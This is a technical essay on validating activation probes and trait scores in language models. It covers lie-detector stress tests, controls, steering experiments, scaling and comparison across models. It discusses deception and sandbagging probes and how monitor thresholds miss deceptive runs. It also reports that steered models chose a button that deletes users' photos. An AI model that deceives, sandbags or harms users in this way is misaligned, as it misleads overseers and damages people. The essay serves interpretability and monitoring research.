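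A false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, and therefore on where zero is set. If the acting scene raises every score by the same amount, a probe can flag every recital and still rank real lies above them. To check for such a shift, researchers need honest and dishonest answers within the same scene.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made this comparison. They had three models answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 responses, which they used to test eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception.

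The first test scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. Most probes did well, but a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. The next test therefore placed the two answers being compared after the same prompt, for example by having a flat-earther character say that the Earth is round.

They also built tests in which a suspected confounder conflicts with the truth. In the compliance test, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The two answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

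| What the probe was built from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Scenes in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

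An AUC of 0.03, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, means that the probe nearly always ranked the wrong answer in the requested brackets as more truthful. The same probe lost almost no accuracy when both answers followed the same character prompt. Its training data paired true and false replies to identical prompts, which prevented it from learning the prompt but not from learning whether a reply follows instructions.

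The new probe was trained on simple facts, their negations, and questions with instructions to answer incorrectly. In the last group, truth conflicts with compliance, so the perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. The result for the characters is better evidence because the training data contained no characters.

Passing tests for known confounders doesn't guarantee that a probe measures a disposition, though. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and two others, but its AUC was 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so some other confounder must be affecting it.

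The two studies also define lying differently. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false belief as honest because nobody is trying to mislead. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false belief as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, and it could harm a user either way. No probe can fully pass both tests. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the 96% false-alarm rate for the peasant would be close to a success. A researcher therefore has to define the trait before a stress test can show whether a direction measures it.

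Directions for evaluation awareness, which are meant to show whether a model recognises a test, need the same care. If the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts are casual requests, the direction may represent only the format. Gupta and colleagues recommend treating statements like "the model recognized it was being evaluated" as hypotheses that need independent evidence. A useful check would be to write tests as casual requests and ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions, then see whether the score follows the purpose or the format.

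### What each control rules out

Several standard controls each exclude a different explanation, so passing one says little about the others.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out topics | A direction that works only on the original topics | Vocabulary that goes with the trait on any topic |
| Shuffled labels | Separation by chance | Any systematic difference between the sets |
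| Near-identical prompts that vary one quantity | Most differences in wording, topic and length | The state of the user or a character |
| Static word embeddings | Average word associations, if the model does clearly better | Information about the text that depends on context |
| Steering against random directions of equal length | Disruption that any push of that size would cause | Artifacts in the score |

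Testing on held-out topics is a fairly weak check, since the static embeddings pass it. Testing on another dataset is stricter. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on the scenes with lying characters, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUCs were 0.87 and 0.71 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.61 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

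The original probe was less accurate on the new datasets because it weighted the wrong axes, although the information it needed was present. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to the 100 main axes of variation in the original scenes, and probes trained on the new datasets within those axes reached accuracies of 0.87 to 0.95. When the researchers kept only 8 to 15 well-chosen axes and retrained on the original scenes, the probe nearly matched those trained on the new data.

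Choosing those axes required labelled examples from the new datasets. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each axis and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.88 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. The axes that most influenced the original probe's output transferred no better than the full set, which suggests they partly represented features of the original scenes.

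Shuffling the labels shows how well a direction would perform if the labels meant nothing. The researcher assigns "trait" and "no trait" at random, builds a direction in the same way, and compares its performance with that of the original direction. This check matters because activations have thousands of coordinates, so a flexible method can separate almost any two small groups.

Suppose all the flattering answers are long and all the others are short. Shuffling the labels mixes long and short answers in both groups, so the shuffled direction contains neither flattery nor length. The real direction will do much better than the shuffled one even if it represents only length. Beating shuffled labels therefore shows that the two sets of answers differ, but not how they differ.

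Near-identical prompts control for length and most of the wording. Anthropic's Tylenol prompts all use the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and change only the number. The "afraid" reading rises at dangerous doses. An average of word vectors could hardly reproduce that rise, because averaging doesn't combine the number with the medicine to determine whether the dose is dangerous.

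With only one template, the score could still be rising just because the numbers are larger. Templates where a larger number is good news can rule this out. For example, the fear score should fall as someone's savings will last for more months.

The medicine prompts are good evidence that the direction responds to the meaning of the situation, but they don't show whose fear it represents. As the dose rises, the user is in more danger, a caring person would be more alarmed, and the coming reply is more likely to contain a warning. Varying the dose in a text that the model only has to translate would help separate these explanations, since the danger described would be the same but the model would have no reason to warn anyone.

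In a checklist for researchers, Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend matching the two sets of examples on topic, length, tone and style, and adding examples that have the trait's surface features but not the trait itself. Studies often omit these additional examples, which revealed the problem with the deception probes.

### Why steering does not validate a score

A direction that works for steering can still measure a trait poorly. Steering only requires the direction to contain the trait, whereas measurement also requires it to contain little else that varies between the texts. Researchers often treat steering as the decisive test because it shows that a direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't test this second requirement.

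In the running example, adding 10 units of the direction (0.174, 0.696, 0.696) to an activation raises the trait coordinate by about 7. In a space with 3,584 coordinates, a random direction of the same length would typically change it by less than 0.2, so the direction would easily pass a steering test against random directions. But a response with three units of the trait and a response with one unit and more style would both score 2.09 on it.

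The Pain Axis study has an unusually thorough steering test. In the button experiment with Qwen 2.5 32B, Tagliabue and colleagues steered the model with the pain direction and with 100 random directions of equal length. In four comparisons, the model chose the harmful button in 76% to 94% of trials with the pain direction and in 5% to 21% with a typical random one. At most five of the 100 random directions matched the pain direction's effect in any comparison.

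The result was less clear for five buttons that were also described as relieving the model's pain, where 22 of the 100 random directions had at least as much effect. A study that tried only one or two random directions could easily have reached the wrong conclusion either way.

Testing whether an effect is specific to a trait also requires comparing it with the effects of other meaningful directions, not only random ones. When the alternative was a button that did nothing, the model deleted the user's photos in 75% of trials with the pain direction, 59% with a sadness direction, 13% with random directions and 3% with a fear direction. Since the sadness direction also far exceeded the random ones, a comparison with random directions alone couldn't show that the effect was specific to pain.

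It is also unclear what the steering changed. Tagliabue and colleagues asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, it always gave opposite answers. With the pain direction added, it named the harmful button as both better and worse in 52% of cases, so they don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

The most relevant result for trait scores comes from conversations without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 conversations in which the user insults, dismisses or gaslights the model, all kinds of conversation that score high on the pain direction. They then offered the model a button that deletes the user's photos, and it chose the button in none of 560 trials.

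So a model can score high on a direction without showing the behaviour that steering along it causes. Steering may push activations further than any conversation does. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to the unsteered model's. The researchers also steered at an earlier layer than the one they used for scores, because steering at the later layer had no effect. They add that deleting photos is an extreme option, and that milder harms might have given a different result.

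Removing the direction is another way to test whether a model uses it. Tagliabue and colleagues changed the weights of all 25 models so that no layer could write along the pain direction. In 24 of them, the replies to hostile users stayed essentially the same. This is weak evidence against a role for the direction, because the models showed little distress in the first place.

Gupta and colleagues point out that the direction that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best controls it. The result of a steering test therefore doesn't show whether a score is accurate or useless.

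Anthropic's experiment on preferences comes closer to linking activations with behavior. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They also measured how active each emotion vector was on the words describing each activity. Activities with higher "blissful" scores tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those with higher "hostile" scores tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

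Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's scores and the ratings closely predicted the effect of steering (0.85). This is good evidence that the model uses the information along these directions when it chooses.

Even so, the scores come from descriptions of activities and do not measure how blissful or hostile the model is. One activity was to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings", which the model gave a low rating of 583, compared with 2,465 for being trusted with something important. The model avoided most activities with high "hostile" scores, so a high score is a sign of hostile content and, if anything, of a model that tends to avoid hostility.

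## Putting projections on a scale and comparing models

Differences between the Elo ratings in Anthropic's experiment can be converted into predicted choices. When steering raises an activity's rating by 212 points, the standard Elo formula predicts that the model will choose it about 77% of the time over an activity it used to be tied with. A projection of 2.09 can't be converted this way, so a researcher has to put it on a scale before calling it high or comparing it with another model's score.

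### Why a raw projection has no unit

Each layer reads the residual stream through a normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard length. Doubling the embeddings and everything the layers add to them would therefore double the length of every activation without changing the rescaled versions or the model's answers. The default response in the running example would nevertheless score 4.18 instead of 2.09. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, points out that the scaling factor could even differ from layer to layer, and excludes measures that such a rescaling would change.

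Activation lengths vary a lot. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an argument for why they grow with depth. If each layer adds a vector of length one, and these vectors point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, so the total after $L$ layers has length $\sqrt{L}$, which is 2 after four layers and 6 after 36. Later layers have to add longer vectors to have much influence on the total, which makes the activations grow even faster.

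The growth also differs between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that activations became 4.3 times as long across the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4 times in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 times in Gemma-2-2B. A projection from a late layer of the Qwen model could therefore be four times as large as one from an early layer, even if the trait makes up the same share of both activations.

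### The usual scales

Dividing a projection by the average activation length at its layer cancels any rescaling of the model. It also treats length as fixed within a layer, which seems roughly right. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that lengths cluster tightly in seven models from four families, so activations differ mostly in direction.

Dividing projections by the average activation length can make models that behave the same way look different, because most of that length can come from the common offset. In the running example, the average length is about 100, so the default response's projection of 2.09 becomes 0.021. A second model with the same trait and style differences but an offset of 50 would get 0.042, twice as much. Dividing by the average length after centering avoids this, but the unit then depends on how varied the texts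 are.

**Length of the trait vector.** *Neural Transparency* divided projections by the length of the mean difference to make traits more comparable, but the scores' ranges still differed greatly between traits. The paper also describes a check worth copying, in which the researchers generated five system prompts at each of five levels of a trait, then fitted a line between the intended level and the score at each layer. If scores don't rise steadily from level one to level five, they are a poor measure of degree, even if they separate the two extremes.

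A z-score is a text's projection minus the mean projection of a pool of texts, divided by the pool's standard deviation, so it depends on which texts are in the pool. Suppose ordinary support chats average 1.5 on the direction with a standard deviation of 0.3. The default response's projection of 2.09 is then about two standard deviations above average. In a pool that also includes role-played flatterers, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the same response is about 0.6 standard deviations below average.

 

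Standardising scores within each model, as Tagliabue and colleagues did for their 420 conversations, sets every model's average to zero. The scores can then show which conversations rank high within a model, but not which model scores higher overall.

Frising and Balcells used a regression to convert a projection into points on a personality questionnaire. They also plotted their fictional characters against percentiles from 300,000 human respondents. Placing a model on those percentiles would require assuming that the questionnaire works the same way for models as for people.

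**Percentiles and false-alarm rates.** A researcher can instead report the percentage of ordinary chat responses that score below a given projection. Shifting the zero or changing the unit doesn't affect this percentile. Percentiles are useful for monitoring because they give an estimate of how many false alarms a threshold will cause. The estimate is reliable only if the ordinary chat resembles the text being monitored. It also requires many chat responses, since only five out of 500 lie above a 1% threshold.

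*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, shows how much a probe's detection rate depends on the threshold. Its falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can be high even if the probe misses most deceptive runs at the strict threshold a monitor uses.

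The method used to calibrate the threshold also affects a probe's detection rate. *Did you lie?* (2026) reimplemented the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found that the released code set its threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. The described method instead uses the 99th percentile of response scores, each averaged over the response's tokens. Switching to the described method with the same probe cut the detection rate on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

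### Interpolating between two anchors

Ma and colleagues put projections on a judge's 0 to 100 scale with a method called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation. The model answers questions under three kinds of prompt: trait-promoting, trait-suppressing and neutral. GPT-4.1-mini rates the first two sets of answers, and the average ratings, $s^+$ and $s^-$, serve as anchors. The judge never rates the neutral answers. Their average activation determines where between the anchors the model belongs:

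$$c = \frac{(\mu^0 - \mu^-)\cdot(\mu^+ - \mu^-)}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert^2} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = s^- + c\,(s^+ - s^-)$$

Here $\mu^+$, $\mu^-$ and $\mu^0$ are the average activations under the promoting, suppressing and neutral prompts. In the running example, with the default responses as the neutral ones, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ is (1, 4, 4) and $\mu^0 - \mu^-$ is (0, 1, 2). The coefficient is 12/33, or about 0.364. If the judge's anchors are 10 and 90, the score is 10 + 0.364 × 80, or about 39.

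The coefficient is the earlier projection score, 2.09, divided by the distance between the two averages, 5.745. Doubling all the activations doubles both numbers and leaves the coefficient unchanged, which solves the problem of the missing unit. However, the division does not remove confounds. The default response has a quarter of the trait found under the promoting prompts. That alone would give a score of 30, and writing style accounts for the other nine points.

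The method can compensate for stronger promoting prompts only if the judge's ratings can rise enough to match. If stronger prompts double the mean difference to (2, 8, 8), the coefficient halves to 0.18, and the judge would have to rate the new answers 170 to keep the model's score at 39. Since ratings stop at 100, the score can be no higher than 26, even though the model's neutral answers haven't changed.

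Ma and colleagues clip the coefficient to the range from 0 to 1. A model whose neutral answers lie beyond the promoting average therefore gets exactly $s^+$, the judge's rating of answers from a prompted persona. Clipping prevents impossible scores, but it also hides evidence that the anchors don't fit and removes variation that would count against the method. Reporting the unclipped coefficient would be better.

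### Stable scores that disagree with behaviour

Ma and colleagues tested the method on three small chat models with ten sets of prompts. The table gives means and standard deviations across sets with different questions.

| Trait and model | 50-item questionnaire | Judged open-ended answers | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, Llama-3-8B | 42.5 ± 10.40 | 12.06 ± 3.10 | 32.07 ± 1.13 |
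| Neuroticism, Qwen 2.5-7B | 45.0 ± 18.10 | 28.79 ± 2.88 | 36.45 ± 0.83 |
| Neuroticism, Mistral-7B | 20.0 ± 8.60 | 15.23 ± 4.96 | 35.16 ± 1.35 |
| Extraversion, Llama-3-8B | 57.5 ± 9.80 | 39.28 ± 4.43 | 51.02 ± 1.27 |
| Extraversion, Qwen 2.5-7B | 47.5 ± 10.50 | 58.82 ± 15.31 | 42.89 ± 2.49 |
| Extraversion, Mistral-7B | 75.0 ± 11.20 | 36.98 ± 24.86 | 60.15 ± 5.89 |

Interpolation had the smallest standard deviation for every trait and model, including the three traits left out here. This is good evidence that the scores are repeatable when the questions or persona instructions change. The variants kept the other settings fixed, so the results provide little evidence about how the score would change with another neutral prompt, which directly affects $\mu^0$.

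The levels are harder to accept because the two methods disagree. Llama scores 32 on neuroticism by interpolation and 12 by judged answers, a gap more than six times the larger standard deviation. For extraversion, the two methods rank the three models in opposite orders. The judged averages are noisy, especially Mistral's, but with ten prompt sets the gap between Qwen and Llama is nearly four standard errors. The questionnaire gives the same order as interpolation, so it isn't clear which method is wrong.

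Psychologists call repeatability "reliability". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) distinguishes it from validity, which is whether a test measures the intended trait, and gives the example of a sycophancy test that only measures politeness. A method that returned 35 for every model would be perfectly repeatable, with a standard deviation of zero, but it wouldn't measure the trait. Interpolation puts the three models within 4.4 points on neuroticism, while the scores from their judged answers span 16.7 points, so some of interpolation's stability may come from compressing real differences.

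Questionnaires have a similar problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire could look internally consistent even when they did not fit the five-trait structure found in people. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite.

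Ma and colleagues describe their main claim as lower variance, not a calibrated level independent of the judge. They acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the anchors, and that clipping and averaging don't guarantee calibration when it lies off that line. They also list correlated trait directions, incomplete prompt sets, the need for access to activations, and mostly single-turn tests as limitations. Their mathematical argument assumes that trait scores change linearly with small movements along the direction. Interpolation requires the much stronger assumption that scores change linearly over the whole distance between two opposite personas.

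### An audit with behaviour as the baseline

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026) audits 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Its baseline is a judge model's rating of the unsteered answers from 0 to 100, so it doesn't need a zero point for projections. The audit then steers the model along the trait direction and records the average gain at the highest steering strength.

| Label | Baseline rating | Gain from steering | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
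|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (already expressed) | At least 70 | At most 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable (latent) | Below 70 | At least 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable (resistant) | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable direction | 1 | 5 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil" because the model refused to write the positive examples. Moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed up to ten per model.

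"Natural" describes the model's answers to questions written to bring out the trait. One of the questions for humour is "Tell me a joke", so a high rating partly reflects the request. The two conditions also overlap, because a trait with a baseline above 90 can't gain more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. The audit lists humour among gpt-oss-20b's most natural traits, even though steering towards humour lowered the rating by 27 points.

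A resistant trait may still have a usable direction. The researchers extracted an "evil" direction from a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned to be less restrained, and added it to the original model. The average evil rating rose to 62 at the best layer, with a standard deviation of 44, so the effect varied widely between answers. "Resistant" therefore describes what the standard extraction method could achieve, and does not show that the model lacks the trait.

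The judge is gpt-oss-20b itself. On three traits, its ratings of a third model followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's, but this doesn't rule out bias when it rates its own answers. The audit also doesn't compare against random directions, so some of the gains could come from disruption that a strong push in any direction would cause.

### Which comparisons between models are defensible

Separately trained models have no common coordinates. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change what the model computes. A direction built in the same model would rotate with the activations, so its scores would stay the same. A direction from another model would be arbitrary in this one, even if both models have 3,584 coordinates. Fine-tuned versions start with the original model's coordinates, which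 is why the "evil" direction could transfer.

Building a direction separately in each model does not give the models a common unit. Suppose two models' default responses are both 4 units from their trait-opposing averages, but the first model expresses sycophancy more strongly when playing sycophantic personas. Its promoting and opposing averages are 10 units apart, and the second model's are 5 units apart. Dividing by these gaps gives coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8, so the second model looks twice as sycophantic only because its personas are weaker. Anchoring the scale to a judge's ratings of the personas can correct this. If the judge rates the first model's opposing and promoting personas 10 and 90, and the second's 10 and 50, both models score 42. The correction works only if differences in rating are proportional to the distances.

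| Comparison | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Texts by several models, all read by one fixed model | Claims about what the models write |
| A model and its fine-tuned version, with the same direction and reference mean | Claims about change, if unrelated text shows no similar shift |
| Separately trained models, each with its own direction | Claims about which prompts score higher within each model |
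| Interpolated scores of separately trained models | Tentative claims about levels, if judged behaviour agrees |
| Raw projections of separately trained models | No claim about which has more of the trait |

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* takes the first approach. For each measure, one fixed model processes every agent's speech, reasoning and memory notes, so the agents' scores share a scale. *AgentDecept* similarly used GLM-4.7-Flash to process transcripts of Gemini's actions.

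Giving models the same test can still produce misleading differences between them. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. They attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick a particular option, regardless of what the item was about. In people, the figure was 9% to 16%. Activation scores don't involve choosing an option, but a model's usual style could create similarly misleading differences in them.

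Similar profiles are weak evidence as well. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored posts on 26 psychological dimensions with two text-analysis tools. A post's two profiles had an average correlation of 0.71, although the tools agreed poorly on individual dimensions. This can happen if some dimensions score high in nearly every text. Two chat models' profiles could likewise correlate because both models are polite and rarely enraged.

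### Reporting one score

A useful report states all three baselines with the number. For the running example, it could read: "The average default response scored 2.09 for sycophancy. The direction runs from answers under suppressing prompts to answers under promoting prompts. Zero is the average suppressed answer, and the suppressed and promoted averages are 5.74 apart." The report should also give the layer, the pooling method and the prompts.

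The researcher should then recompute the score with at least two reference means and two contrast sets. The table shows these scores for three activations: a single response at (100, 3, 0), the average default response and the average trait-promoting response.

| Contrast set | Reference mean | Single response | Default | Trait-promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default responses | Trait-opposing | 2.41 | 1.87 | 5.61 |
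| Default responses | Neutral corpus | 3.21 | 2.67 | 6.41 |
| Neutral corpus | Trait-opposing | 1.22 | 2.04 | 5.31 |
| Neutral corpus | Neutral corpus | 3.27 | 4.08 | 7.35 |

The trait-promoting prompts raise the score above the default in every row, so the researcher can report that increase. The contrast set affects whether the single response shows more of the trait than the default, and both choices affect whether the default scores above 3. The researcher should report these two questions as unresolved, even if the preferred settings give a clear answer.

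Agreement across all the rows could still reflect a confound that every contrast set shares, so the last step is to check the direction against behaviour that was not used to build it. For sycophancy, the researcher could ask factual questions, object to the model's correct answers and count how often the model changes them. A new system prompt that raises the score should also make the model change correct answers more often. If it only makes the answers warmer, the direction probably measures warmth.
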